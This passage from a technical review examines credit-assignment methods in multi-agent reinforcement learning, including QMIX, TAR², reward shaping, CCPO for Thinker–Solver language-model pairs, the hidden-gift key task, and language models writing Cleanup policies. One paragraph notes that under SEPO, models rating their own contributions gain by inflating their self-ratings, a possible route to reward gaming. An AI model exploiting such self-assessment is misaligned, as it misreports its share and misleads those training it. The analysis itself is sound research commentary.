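$$Q_{\text{tot}} = \sum_i Q_i(h_i, a_i).$$

After training, each agent picks the action with the highest individual value, and together these choices maximise the sum. But a sum can't express the rule in the cleaning example. If all eight combinations of cleaning and not cleaning are equally common, the best-fitting sum assigns 5 points to each cleaner. Cleaning actually adds 10 points when exactly one other agent cleans and 0 otherwise.

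QMIX, by Rashid and colleagues, replaces the sum with a network that combines the agents' estimates and can take account of the full state. The only restriction is that raising one agent's estimate may never lower the team's:

$$\frac{\partial Q_{\text{tot}}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0.$$

QMIX can represent the cleaning rule, because adding a cleaner never reduces the result. It can't represent every case in which an action helps or hurts depending on what the others do at the same moment, such as two agents who get a reward only if exactly one of them goes through a narrow door. Its individual estimates rank each agent's own actions but don't measure how much of the result that agent caused.

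### Spreading a final reward over an episode

These methods don't address rewards that arrive only when the episode ends, and discounting gives such rewards almost no weight in an agent's early choices. In *Agent-Time Attention for Sparse Rewards Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, She, Gupta and Kochenderfer proposed a network that redistributes these rewards across time and agents. Kapoor, Swamy and colleagues (2024) developed the idea into TAR² (Temporal-Agent Reward Redistribution) in *Agent-Temporal Credit Assignment for Optimal Policy Preservation in Sparse Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

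TAR² works on a finished episode, for which the team has received a single reward $R$:

1. A network reads the whole episode. One part of it looks for the moments that mattered for the result, and another looks for the agents that mattered at each moment.
2. Each step $t$ gets a weight $w_t$ between 0 and 1, and the weights of all the steps add up to 1.
3. Within each step, each agent $i$ gets a weight $w_{i,t}$ between 0 and 1, and these also add up to 1.
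4. The agent's reward for that step is $r_{i,t} = w_{i,t}\, w_t\, R$.

Suppose the team earned 10 points and the network gives step 40 a weight of 0.3, so that step is worth 3 points. If the agent that opened a door on that step has a weight of 0.9, it receives 2.7 points and its teammates share the remaining 0.3. Each agent can then learn from its own stream of rewards with an ordinary single-agent algorithm.

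These rewards sum to exactly $R$ over all steps and agents. This property, called return equivalence, doesn't guarantee that the shares are correct. Splitting $R$ equally among all agents and steps would satisfy it, and so would giving all of $R$ to the wrong agent.

Earlier methods trained a model to predict rewards that add up to the team's result. In a revised version of their work, *Redistributing Rewards Across Time and Agents for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Kapoor, Tessera and colleagues (2025) object that this makes the methods' guarantees depend on the model's accuracy. If the model predicts rewards that sum to 12 when the team earned 10, the agents learn from 2 points the team never earned. In TAR², the network can produce contribution scores on any scale, and the result is then divided according to each score's share of the total. Scores of 2, 1 and 1 turn a result of 10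 into 5, 2.5 and 2.5. The rewards add up to the team's result even if the network is inaccurate, but the division among agents still depends on the scores.

In a dilemma like Harvest, the formula cannot give an agent a negative share for destroying a patch if the team's result is positive. All the weights are positive, so the agent receives at worst zero for that step. A zero can still discourage the action if the agent's critic predicted more, but the calculation omits the lost apples because TAR² divides only the reward that the team received.

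Kapoor and colleagues (2024) split the score that an agent learns from into the part due to its own contributions to the team's reward and the part due to everyone else's, and treat the second part as noise. This is correct only if an agent's contributions include everything it caused. In Cleanup, an agent that cleans makes apples grow for other players to eat. If the model credits those apples to the players who picked them, removing the noise also removes the agent's reason to clean.

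### Prompt rewards that leave the best choice alone

Extra rewards can lead an agent astray. If a designer pays a football agent for every touch of the ball, it may learn to tap the ball back and forth and never shoot. Potential-based reward shaping, which Andrew Ng and colleagues introduced for single agents in 1999, is a way of adding rewards without this risk. The designer chooses a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number that says how promising each state is, and on every step pays the agent

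$$F(s, s') = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows $s$. Over a whole episode, nearly everything cancels. The discounted payments sum to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If the potential is zero once the episode has ended, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ is left. The agent has no influence on its starting state, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and the best policy stays the same.

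Suppose the potential in Harvest is 2 points for every living patch, with a discount factor of 0.99. An agent that strips a patch immediately loses 1.98 points. On every later step it gets 0.02 points more than it would have with the patch alive, and it gets the rest back at the end of the episode. Discounted to the moment the agent stripped the patch, these later gains total exactly 1.98 points. The agent therefore gets an immediate penalty for stripping the patch, but no net loss from the potential over the whole episode.

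Potential-based shaping therefore helps with credit assignment more purely than guilt, envy or a taboo, whose changes to the reward do not cancel out. But this also limits how much it can help in a social dilemma. Kapoor and colleagues cite a theorem that, in games with several players who each have their own reward and potential, this kind of shaping leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of policies in which no player can gain by changing only its own policy. If universal defection was an equilibrium before shaping, it is still one afterwards.

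In the earlier example of the stripped site, taking the apple gained the player 0.02 points even after subtracting all its later losses, and no shaping potential can reverse that. Shaping could still matter in a game with both a cooperative and a selfish equilibrium, because it can affect which one the agents reach as they learn.

The 2025 paper claims that TAR² is equivalent to potential-based shaping and therefore preserves the optimal policy regardless of how accurate its model is. One objection is that a published version of the proof defines an agent's potential at step $t$ as the sum of all its shares up to that step. This potential depends on the team's final result and on weights that the network assigned after seeing the whole episode, whereas the theorem requires a potential that depends only on the current state. As a result, the shaping rewards no longer cancel. They add up to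 the agent's total share of $R$, which its own actions can change.

Suppose a team can earn 10 points with half of the credit going to one agent, or 8 points with 90% going to that agent. An agent that learns from its shares gets 5 in the first case and 7.2 in the second, so it prefers the worse result for the team. The proof adds the shares to the team's original reward, which narrows the difference, but the agent still gets more in the second case (15.2) than in the first (15). This example doesn't show whether a trained network would divide credit this way, and the experiments are better evidence on that question.

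### Battles and football

Kapoor and colleagues tested the method in three scenarios of SMACLite, a lightweight version of a StarCraft benchmark in which a team of units fights another army, and three of Google Research Football. Both games normally give frequent rewards, so the researchers added these up and gave the total only when the episode ended.

TAR² learned faster than four other ways of dividing the delayed reward and reached higher returns in all six scenarios. With an equal split among all steps and agents, returns levelled off early. STAS, an attention network that approximates Shapley values, generally came closest to TAR². In the football scenarios, agents trained with TAR² also matched or beat agents that received the frequent rewards directly. Agents learned more slowly or less steadily when the researchers removed the final result from the network's input, the normalisation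 step, or an extra training task of predicting each agent's actions.

The researchers plotted the agents' rewards but not their win rates, so it is hard to say how far the gains in reward led to more wins. The delay was also artificial. When a unit in SMACLite damages an enemy, the reward arises on that step, even though the agents receive it later. The network has to work out when the reward arose, and the episode contains the evidence. The harm from stripping a patch in Harvest has no such moment, because it consists of apples that fail to appear over hundreds of steps. To detect this harm, a network would have to compare episodes in which the patch survived with episodes in which it didn't.

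In *A Causality-Inspired Spatial-Temporal Return Decomposition Approach for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) dispute a different assumption, that a team's reward is the sum of its members' contributions. In their example, the attackers in a team game may depend on a medic for their success, but the medic's contribution doesn't fit naturally into a sum. The two-out-of-three rule for cleaning is a simpler case of the same problem.

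In CAST, a method by Zhang and colleagues, each agent has a hidden individual reward, and the team's reward is a nonlinear mixture of all of them. CAST also learns which features of the state affect each agent's reward, which would let a researcher check why an agent received a given amount of credit. Zhang and colleagues argue that if the mixture is invertible, CAST can recover the individual rewards up to an increasing or decreasing transformation, such as a logarithm. They add that any increasing transformation leads to the same optimal policy.

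That last step holds for a single reward but not always for a series of them. An agent that can choose between one reward of 4 and two rewards of 1.5 should take the 4. If it learns from the square roots, it compares 2 with about 2.45 and takes the two smaller rewards. An agent weighing one apple now against many small losses later would face this kind of choice.

### Crediting one language model in a team of two

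Recent work on language models has revived the difference reward. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) trains pairs of models to solve mathematics problems. One model, the Thinker, writes out some reasoning, and the other, the Solver, reads it and gives the final answer. In ordinary training, both get the same reward, which depends on whether the answer is right, so a Thinker that writes nonsense still gets full credit when the Solver ignores it and answers correctly.

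The CCPO method also has the Solver answer the same problem without the Thinker's text. The Thinker's credit is the pair's reward minus the reward the Solver gets alone. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the credit is 1 when only the pair was right, −1 when the Solver was right only on its own, and 0 when the Thinker made no difference.

The Solver gets no such credit, because removing it would leave no answer to score. It learns from a mixture of the pair's result and the result it gets working alone. The pair's result counts for more when the Thinker has a better record of helping.

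Li and colleagues show that subtracting the Solver's solo result doesn't bias learning, because that result doesn't depend on what the Thinker wrote. Whether it reduces noise depends on the problem. If the size of the Thinker's learning step is unrelated to the outcome, the subtraction reduces noise when the pair is right more than half the time and increases it when the pair is right less often. The theorem compares CCPO with a shared reward from which nothing is subtracted, but in the main experiments the shared reward also had a baseline, because they used GRPO, an algorithm that judges each answer against the average of several answers to the same problem.

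The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two sets of test problems after training with GRPO. MATH500 resembles the training problems, and AMC23 comes from a competition.

| Model | MATH500, shared reward | MATH500, CCPO | AMC23, shared reward | AMC23, CCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 60.0 | 61.0 | 20.0 | 35.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 51.8 | 53.4 | 25.0 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 75.4 | 77.6 | 57.5 | 45.0 |
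| Qwen3, 4B | 78.0 | 79.4 | 42.5 | 52.5 |

CCPO was ahead on MATH500 with all four models, but only by 1 to 2.2 points, with one training run per figure. With 500 questions, chance alone gives each score a standard error of about 2 points. The differences on AMC23 are larger, but some favor CCPO and others don't, and they amount to four to six questions out of 40. With another training algorithm, GSPO, CCPO scored 84.4% on MATH500 for one model, below the shared reward's 87.0%. CCPO also uses more computation because of the extra answers. Li and colleagues did not compare it with COMA or Shapley values, and they advise caution about small differences.

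Removing the Thinker from trained pairs lowered accuracy by between 1.4 and 4.6 points, so the Solvers were making some use of the Thinker's text, though they could do most of the work without it. In such cases, a removal test gives mostly zero credits. CCPO then rescales the credits among several attempts at the same problem, which can turn zeros into penalties. This happens, for example, if two attempts earned 1 and two earned 0.

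A second method in the same paper, SEPO, has the two models rate their own and each other's contributions. The ratings can move a model's reward only slightly above or below the score for the answer, but a larger share for one model means a smaller share for the other. Each model therefore gains by rating itself highly when it expects the answer to be right. This creates a small conflict of interest in a team that had none, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that such ratings may be exploitable.

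### Why a selfish agent would refuse the charge

In all these methods, someone else sets the rewards that the agents learn from. This is reasonable for a football team or a pair of models with one owner. In a social dilemma, however, each agent already has its own reward, and the credit a formula assigns the agent may have little to do with that reward.

For the stripped site, the difference reward gives the player who takes the apple −24, although that player still comes out slightly ahead by its own reward. Training the player on the difference reward will produce restraint by replacing its goal with the group's. The player had judged its own interests correctly, so a more accurate account of the damage gives it no reason to stop.

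The earlier public goods game has the same gap. The difference reward for contributing is 2 points, but the contributor ends up 0.4 points worse off. An agent that maximizes the difference reward therefore contributes every time, and any agent that still maximizes its own reward can exploit it.

The division could still be useful to agents that keep their own goals if the charge were enforced. For example, a Shapley value of 6.25 apples could set the size of a fine, or of a payment from an overharvester to the others. Someone would then have to spend resources collecting it from players who would rather not pay. COMA, TAR² and CCPO have no such step because a team with a common goal doesn't need one.

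## When the helpful act of another agent cannot be seen

A common goal removes the reason to defect, but a team can still fail because its members don't find out which of their own acts helped. In *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Malenfant and Richards (2025) designed a game with this credit assignment problem but no conflict of interest. The *Reinforcement Learning Journal* published an extended version of the paper in 2026.

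A hidden gift is an act that helps somebody who can't tell that anyone acted. For example, someone might leave the parking spot in front of a neighbour's house free while the neighbour is out. A player in Harvest who spares the last apples in a patch also gives a hidden gift, since whoever comes by later sees only that apples grow there. Payments, marks and reputations are no help with such gifts, because they depend on somebody noticing the act.

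The game is called the Manitokan task, after effigies where Indigenous nations of the North American plains left goods for whoever passed next.

### One key for two doors

Two agents move around a four-by-four grid. Each has its own locked door, but there is only one key. An agent sees just the nine squares around it. It can step forward, turn left or right, pick up the key, drop it, or open its door. The agents, the doors and the key start each episode in random places.

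An agent gets 0.5 points as soon as it opens its door. Once both doors are open, each agent gets 1 more point and the episode ends. Otherwise, the episode ends after 150 steps.

For both agents to finish with the full 1.5 points each, the first has to fetch the key, open its door and drop the key, and the second has to find the key and open the other door. If the first agent keeps the key, it finishes with 0.5 points and its partner with nothing. The second agent can't tell whether its partner dropped the key or whether the key was there from the start.

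Keeping the key after using it earns nothing, so an agent that cares only about its own points should drop it. By contrast, the player at the stripped site made a small net gain by taking the apple. Dropping the key is worthwhile even though the reward is delayed. With the study's discount factor of 0.99, a point that arrives 40 steps after the drop is worth 0.67 at the time of the drop, and even after 150 steps it would be worth 0.22. An agent that keeps a used key has therefore failed to learn something that would benefit it.

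Dropping the key is still hard to learn because it benefits the agent only under two conditions. The agent must already have opened its own door, since dropping the key earlier puts its 0.5 points at risk, and its partner must have learned what to do with a key.

### Worse than acting at random

Malenfant and Richards tested nine algorithms. The simplest was a plain policy gradient method, an actor-critic of the kind used in many of the Harvest and Cleanup studies. COMA, VDN, QMIX and QTRAN learn from a joint estimate of the team's value. Three others were versions of PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which limits how far a policy can move in one update. Of these, IPPO trains the agents separately, MAPPO gives them a central critic, and SAF lets them communicate. MAVEN is designed to improve exploration.

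The policies had a memory of the episode so far. Each algorithm had ten training runs with different random seeds, and each run lasted 10,000 episodes in each of 32 parallel copies of the game.

Every algorithm ended up opening both doors less often than agents that acted at random, which themselves succeeded in only a few per cent of episodes. They failed in different ways:

- MAPPO and SAF agents learned to open their own doors but almost never dropped the key.
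- IPPO agents also opened their own doors. Their key drops went up and down, with one agent dropping the key more often as the other did so less.
- VDN, QMIX, QTRAN and MAVEN agents dropped the key fairly often at first, then learned to hold it or stay away from it. Their drop rate fell to exactly zero, and the VDN, QMIX and QTRAN agents lost most of their individual rewards as well.
- COMA agents still dropped the key occasionally, but the counterfactual baseline made their training unstable.

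Malenfant and Richards think that shared value estimates caused the complete collapses. A shared estimate covers both agents, so signals from the partner that got nothing can drown out the reward of the agent that opened its door. Drops that come too early also bring no reward, which makes the learning signal even less clear.

Another of their experiments, which trained a single agent with one key and one door, suggests a second cause. Plain policy gradient and PPO agents learned this task, but DQN, a standard algorithm that learns action values, never settled above 50% success even after an extensive search for good settings. VDN, QMIX and QTRAN also learn action values, so they may have failed because they couldn't reliably find a key and a door, rather than because the gift was hard to learn. MAPPO and SAF are better evidence that the gift itself is hard to learn, because their agents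 did open doors and then kept the key.

### Telling agents what they have just done

An agent with such a narrow view may not know whether it has already opened its door. Malenfant and Richards therefore added two inputs showing whether the agent's door was open and whether the agent held the key. They repeated the experiment with COMA, MAPPO, QMIX and the plain agents, and all four again ended below the random policy.

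Once each agent also received its own last action as an input, the plain policy gradient agents opened both doors far more often than random agents and earned more in total. COMA, MAPPO and QMIX agents still failed. The plain agents' success varied widely between runs and during training.

Malenfant and Richards reason that agents previously couldn't observe themselves dropping the key. An agent that has a memory and receives its last action as an input can retain the information that it dropped the key until the collective reward arrives. This would be a real improvement in temporal credit assignment, since the agents' rewards are unchanged.

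However, the earlier input already contained much of this information. An agent that remembers seeing "holding the key" switch from yes to no can tell that it let go of the key. Since that input didn't help, knowing the last action may have helped with something else, such as navigation. An agent that sees only nine squares can track its position much more easily if it knows whether it just turned or stepped forward. Telling agents only about their drops, or only about their movements, would separate the two explanations.

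In a further experiment that varied the number of past actions, one was enough. The agents did worse with two or four, but with eight or sixteen they did about as well as with one. Shuffling the order of eight past actions reduced success almost to zero, so the agents were using the sequence of events. This result fits both explanations, because a route also depends on the order of its turns.

In all of these versions, the agent that received the key got no information about where the key came from, yet the plain agents still solved the task. The recipient only has to use a key when it finds one, which it can learn from its own reward. The giver has to learn the effect of its own act, which is harder. Malenfant and Richards didn't test agents that could see each other's drops, so their experiments show little about how much hiding the drops adds to the difficulty.

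They don't establish why PPO agents failed even with the last action, but they suggest that PPO's limit on policy changes may need an additional correction when the reward keeps shifting. They also didn't test another difference in the published settings. All three PPO methods trained on chunks of 10 steps, and the settings list no such limit for the plain agents. If the chunks also cut short the training of the agents' memory, PPO agents would have had little chance to learn to remember a drop until the reward arrived.

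### Why the value of a gift keeps changing

The plain agents' unreliable success led Malenfant and Richards to analyse what the giver is trying to estimate. They split an agent's expected return into a part from its own door and a part from the collective reward $r^c$, which arrives at the last step $T$:

$$J^i = J^i_{\text{own}} + J^i_c, \qquad J^i_c = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^T r^c\right].$$

Once agent $i$ has opened its own door and dropped the key, only its partner $j$, which is still learning, can bring about the second part. Suppose the partner picks up a dropped key and opens its door with probability $q$, after 40 steps on average. Dropping the key is then worth about $0.67q$, which is 0.03 points early in training, when $q$ might be 0.05, and 0.6 points later, when $q$ might be 0.9. An agent that learned the value of dropping from its early experience would later underestimate it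 about twentyfold, and would then give its partner fewer chances to practise.

Malenfant and Richards add a correction to the policy gradient for this moving target. An ordinary policy gradient treats a reward as a fixed number that the environment pays. The correction estimates how $r^c$ itself changes as the agents' policies change. They obtain it in four steps:

1. Assume that the episode succeeded and that the partner also learns by policy gradient. Such a learner changes its policy in proportion to the logarithm of its action probabilities.
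2. Use that logarithm to weight the collective reward, which gives the estimate $\hat J^i_c = \mathbb{E}[\log \pi^j_c \; r^c]$. Here $\pi^j_c$ is the probability that the partner gave to its final action.
3. Differentiate with respect to agent $i$'s parameters $\theta^i$. The partner's policy doesn't contain them, so the derivative applies only to the reward. Treating the two factors as independent gives $\nabla_{\theta^i}\hat J^i_c = \mathbb{E}[\log \pi^j_c]\;\mathbb{E}[\nabla_{\theta^i} r^c]$.
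4. Divide by the first factor, which leaves the quantity they wanted:

$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla_{\theta^i} r^c] = \frac{\nabla_{\theta^i}\hat J^i_c}{\mathbb{E}[\log \pi^j_c]}.$$

The corrected learning rule takes the ordinary policy gradient and adds a second derivative computed from this estimate. This form of the rule still requires an agent to know its partner's policy.

The other version, self-correction, uses only the agent's own rewards, value estimates and action probabilities. Malenfant and Richards let each agent substitute its own policy for its partner's because both agents receive the same collective reward and have the same best policy. The agent divides the correction term by the logarithm of the probability it gave to its own last action, so the correction grows as that probability rises. Dividing enlarges the term about 1.4 times at a probability of 0.5 and about 9.5 times at 0.9.

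The derivation doesn't fully cover self-correction. Step 3 treats the policy as constant with respect to the agent's parameters because the policy belongs to another agent, but an agent's own policy depends on those parameters. Self-correction is better seen as a rule of thumb suggested by the derivation, and the evidence for it comes from the experiments.

The published settings list a joint policy network for the plain agents and a separate critic for each. If "joint" means that the two agents share one policy network, each agent's own policy is also its partner's, so doing without access to the partner's policy is not a significant achievement.

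### Steadier learning, by an unstated amount

Malenfant and Richards trained the plain agents again, for 26,000 episodes, with the last action as an input. They compared four versions: no correction, the full correction, self-correction, and a bonus for keeping the policy random, a common way to steady learning. All four reached fairly high success.

The methods differed more in reliability. Without a correction, the variance of the success rate was high and had steep spikes. The bonus for randomness reduced it only at the start. The full correction made it somewhat lower and more even, and self-correction gave the lowest variance. Malenfant and Richards suspect that involving a second policy in the update adds noise. They show these differences only in charts and don't give a figure for the size of the reduction.

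Two tuned versions of LOLA, which differentiates through the partner's next learning step, reached about the same median success as self-correction, but their learning was less stable. Self-correction by only one of the two agents still reduced the variance, but success came later and stayed lower than when both used it.

When the researchers reversed the sign of the self-correction term in another test, the agents competed for the key and avoided dropping it. This shows that the term pushes agents towards the collective reward as well as steadying the learning. A useful control would be to double the collective reward without changing the learning rule, to see whether extra weight on that reward has the same effect.

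The paper also reports a correlation of 0.996 between the size of the self-correction term and the success rate. This is partly expected, since the agents compute the term from the collective reward, which they receive only when they succeed.

### Turn order and other rewards

In the standard game, the same agent moves first in every episode. When the researchers alternated the order between episodes, the plain agents' success fell sharply, with one agent gaining reward as the other lost it. When the first mover was chosen at random, success almost disappeared. The researchers suggest that agents become unsure who will reach the key first when both are equally close. A fixed order may let the agents settle into fixed roles, with one fetching the key first and the other waiting for it. If so, they have learned a routine for two particular partners without learning in general that a used key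 is worth leaving.

The researchers also changed the rewards of the plain agents that had their last action as an input:

| Change to the reward | Effect on collective success |
|---|---|
| Bonus for the first key drop after opening one's own door | Rose faster, but agents still struggled |
| Penalty for every step spent holding the key after opening the door | Agents seemed to avoid the key altogether |
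| Small random rewards that fade during training | Fell severely |
| Individual reward only | Disappeared |
| Collective reward only | Much lower |

The bonus arrives on the step of the helpful act and rewards nothing else, so it is as timely and accurate a signal as a designer could provide. It sped up learning, which supports the idea behind guilt, taboos and evolved rewards that agents learn better from a signal close to the act. But it didn't make success reliable. An agent earns the bonus only if it first finds the key and its door, and the collective reward still depends on its partner.

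The penalty shows how an immediate signal can backfire. It is 0.5 points per step in the paper's text but 1 in a caption. Even at the lower figure, an agent that keeps the key for four steps after opening its door loses 2 points, more than the 1.5 it can earn in the whole episode. Until it learns to drop the key in time, it is safest not picking it up at all. In a dilemma such as Harvest, a large fine for overharvesting could similarly teach agents to avoid apples.

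The last two rows show that the agents need both rewards. They learn to open doors from the individual reward, and without that skill a dropped key is useless. With the collective reward alone, an agent gets no reward until both agents have done everything right.

### Spare berries at the crossroads

*Emergent Reciprocity Through Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Nguyen, Malenfant and Richards, 2025) uses a larger environment inspired by the same custom. Four agents move around a 30-by-30 grid divided into quarters with different kinds of berries. Trees in the middle mark a place where agents can leave berries for one another. At the end of the episode, each agent receives a reward that rises exponentially with the number of different kinds it has collected, up to four. Each step carries a small penalty.

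Nguyen and colleagues trained MAPPO agents for 7,000 episodes with ten random seeds. The agents mostly stayed in their own quarter and soon learned almost never to drop berries. The researchers describe the resulting policies as selfish and stable but worse than the agents could have achieved, and conclude that better methods of temporal credit assignment are needed.

The experiment doesn't establish that conclusion, because the giver has less to gain here than in the game with the key. An agent that drops its used key shares in the collective reward, but one that carries a spare berry to the trees has to make the walk and gets no reward for the variety that others collect. It benefits only if others also leave berries and it picks some up. Staying in its own quarter may therefore be its best response when its three partners do the same, and better credit assignment wouldn't change that.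 The agents also explored little, so they may rarely have come across the berries that would have made an exchange worthwhile. Giving all four agents the sum of their rewards would remove the conflict of interest and make the experiment a better test of credit assignment.

### More than two agents, and more than one key

Malenfant and Richards define their task for any number of agents but report experiments with only two. They expect the delay between dropping the key and the collective reward to grow in proportion to the number of agents. If each handover took 40 steps, the first of five agents would wait 160 steps for the last door to open, which is longer than the episode. The reward would also require all four handovers to succeed. If each succeeded 60% of the time, all four would succeed in only 13% of episodes.

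Even a five-agent version would lack some of what makes Harvest hard. In the key task, one act decides whether a single large reward arrives, and chance plays no part in that reward. Sparing an apple in Harvest has only a small, gradual effect, which random regrowth easily hides. So the plain agents' success doesn't show that they could learn the value of sparing a patch.

The failures won't necessarily occur in other settings either. Malenfant and Richards point out that richer environments and more frequent rewards could make credit easier to assign, and that agents able to talk could agree beforehand to leave things for one another. But the failures do show that a common goal and a short delay aren't enough for several well-known algorithms to succeed.

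Self-correction works in fewer settings. It requires the designer to know which rewards are individual and which are collective, and the published algorithm counts any reward of at least 1 point as collective. Harvest has no separate collective reward, only individual rewards for eating apples. Malenfant and Richards prove that the correction is zero when there is no collective reward, so in Harvest it would do nothing unless a designer added one, which would change the agents' objectives.

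Giving agents their own last action as an input is much easier to do in other settings, and some studies of social dilemmas already do it. Wang and colleagues' agents had this input and a memory, but they still overharvested without a reward network.

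## Language models that search for cooperative programs by group score

The agents in the studies so far mostly start with random policies and change them gradually through experience. A language model can instead write a policy directly, as a program. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) had language models write programs for two social dilemmas, run them, and rewrite them based on how the group did. A follow-up from May 2026, *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, adds an outer loop in which another language model revises the first one's instructions and tools.

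One of the two games is Cleanup, with ten agents instead of five and some changed rules. An agent loses 1 point each time it fires the cleaning beam, and fining an agent also removes it from play for 25 steps. The other game is Gathering, in which agents pick apples and can shoot one another out of play. The first study used ten agents in Gathering and the follow-up used four. Apples grow back after a fixed time no matter how many the agents have taken, so overharvesting does no lasting damage. Only Cleanup has a delay between an action and its effect on the shared resource.

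### Writing and rewriting a program

The inner loop gives the model a description of the game, a list of the data that a program can read, and some ready-made functions, such as one that finds the shortest path to an apple. It then repeats four steps, usually about three times:

1. The model writes a Python function that takes the state of the game and an agent's number, and returns that agent's next move.
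2. A checker rejects code that attempts something forbidden, such as opening files, and runs the rest briefly to catch errors. If the code fails, the model sees the error message and tries again.
3. All the agents play several full episodes using the same function.
4. The model receives its own code, the average reward per agent, and four group measures with short definitions: efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace.

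Efficiency is the collective return per step, so a value of 3 means 3,000 points per episode. Peace is the average number of agents in play at each step. Equality can fall below zero here because some agents finish with negative totals.

The function takes the whole map as input, including all the waste and every agent's position. Its input also identifies the agent it is controlling, so it can give agents different jobs even though they share the same code. The model's instructions are to maximize reward per agent. When every agent runs the same code, this means maximizing the average reward, which is the group's total divided by the number of agents, so the model is optimizing for the group from the start.

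Gallego compared this feedback with a version that contained only the code and the average reward. In Cleanup, adding the group measures raised efficiency from 1.79 to 2.75 with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 1.14 to 1.37 with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. In Gathering, the group measures made almost no difference.

Gallego's explanation is that a low average reward in Cleanup can have two causes. Either too few agents clean and the orchard is bare, or too many clean and too few pick. These faults need opposite corrections but can produce the same average, a problem Gallego calls feedback aliasing. The group measures are supposed to distinguish them, since too little cleaning lowers sustainability and too much lowers equality.

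This is plausible, but Gallego didn't test the measures one at a time, and with three runs per condition the ranges overlapped. Too much cleaning doesn't always lower equality. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* reports a case in which all the agents cleaned and none ate, which gave an efficiency of −2.87 and a perfect equality of 1.

### Revising the process

In the two-loop system, Claude Opus 4.6 works as a coding agent on the files that run the inner loop, while Gemini or Sonnet still writes the policies. Each round of the outer loop goes as follows:

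1. The outer model reads the best version of the files so far, the game's source code, and a record of earlier edits and their scores.
2. It edits the files.
3. The inner loop runs with the edited files and produces a policy.
4. The policy plays episodes reserved for scoring. If it beats the best score so far, the edits stay. Otherwise, the outer model returns to the best version.

The outer model may change the inner model's instructions, the feedback, the ready-made functions, and settings such as the number of rewrites. It can't change the game, the scoring, the safety checks or the inner model itself.

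Half of the Cleanup runs optimised for efficiency, and the other half for the total reward of the worst-off agent, a standard inspired by the philosopher John Rawls. The table shows the average of each condition's runs, with two outer-loop runs per condition. The outer loop starts from the hand-designed process. In GEPA, a language model improves only the instructions.

| Inner model | Method | Goal | Efficiency | Equality | Worst-off agent's total |
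|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Hand-designed | – | 1.93 | 0.17 | −159 |
| Gemini | GEPA | Efficiency | 1.34 | −0.10 | −149 |
| Gemini | GEPA | Worst-off agent | 1.76 | 0.90 | 143 |
| Gemini | Outer loop | Efficiency | 3.20 | 0.55 | −211 |
| Gemini | Outer loop | Worst-off agent | 3.16 | 0.98 | 290 |
| Sonnet | Hand-designed | – | 0.86 | −0.02 | −151 |
| Sonnet | GEPA | Efficiency | 1.04 | −0.59 | −164 |
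| Sonnet | GEPA | Worst-off agent | −0.63 | 0.77 | −147 |
| Sonnet | Outer loop | Efficiency | 3.12 | 0.66 | −196 |
| Sonnet | Outer loop | Worst-off agent | 2.57 | 0.91 | 179 |

In Gathering, the outer loop raised efficiency to about 2.5 with both models, from 2.04 with Gemini and 0.03 with Sonnet. Equality averaged at least 0.96, although it was not a goal.

The gain in Cleanup may be smaller than it appears in the table. With Gemini, the hand-designed process averaged 2.75 in the earlier study and 1.93 here, although the maps may have differed. The outer loop also keeps whichever version does best in the scoring episodes, so it can select versions that were lucky. Identical files gave the worst-off agent 295 points on one set of random seeds and 100 on another, and the outer model responded by raising the number of test episodes from 5 to 12. But the average efficiency of all the policies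 written in a round also rose, to between 2.5 and 3.0, so lucky picks can't explain most of the gain.

### Fixed cleaners and rotating duty

When the goal was efficiency, the programs gave agents fixed roles. In the best Gemini run, the two lowest-numbered agents cleaned when the river was nearly clean, and all ten cleaned when waste covered more than 35% of it. The same two agents were therefore always cleaning, and the worst-off agent finished with −182 points.

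When the goal was the worst-off agent's total, both Gemini runs and one Sonnet run rotated the duty. The best Gemini program gives each agent the role

$$\text{role} = \left(\text{agent number} + \lfloor \text{step}/50 \rfloor\right) \bmod 10.$$

Agents in roles 1, 4 and 8 clean, and each of the others picks apples in its own strip of the orchard. Every agent therefore spends 300 of the 1,000 steps on cleaning duty. This program's efficiency was 3.19, and the worst-off agent earned 296 points. The remaining Sonnet run produced a program in which all the agents start cleaning when waste passes 22% and return to picking when it falls below 8%. Its worst-off agent earned slightly more than under Sonnet's rotation.

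The rotation came from the outer model, which wrote the formula almost word for word into the inner model's instructions, along with a warning to rotate the duty whenever the worst-off agent's total was negative. The outer model's own instructions included a suggestion to assign roles, but not to rotate them. Explicit rules for sharing the cleaning appeared in all four runs that optimized for the worst-off agent and in none of the four that optimized for efficiency.

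With a smaller inner model, Gemma 4 26B, optimizing for the worst-off agent's outcome produced higher efficiency (1.71) than optimizing for efficiency itself (0.87). *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* attributes the higher efficiency to the structure that shared duties impose on the program, but each figure comes from a single run.

### How the search assigns credit

A gradient learner in Cleanup has to connect its cleaning with apples that appear later and that other agents may eat. Like the evolution of reward networks, the program search compares totals for whole episodes, so it doesn't have to assign credit to individual steps. But evolution makes random changes and needs thousands of episodes to find which ones help. The published settings suggest that a typical run of the outer loop needed only a few hundred episodes, because a language model can use reasoning to choose its edits.

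Much of that reasoning relies on information the model has before any episode is scored. The outer model can read the game's source code, which contains the rule that waste stops apples from growing. Its instructions also suggest telling the inner model that cleaning is a public good. Researchers have written about Cleanup since 2018, so both models may have seen the game in training. They therefore didn't need the scores to infer that cleaning leads to apples, but the scores helped them work out how much cleaning is enough and, when the goal was to help the worst-off agent, who should do it.

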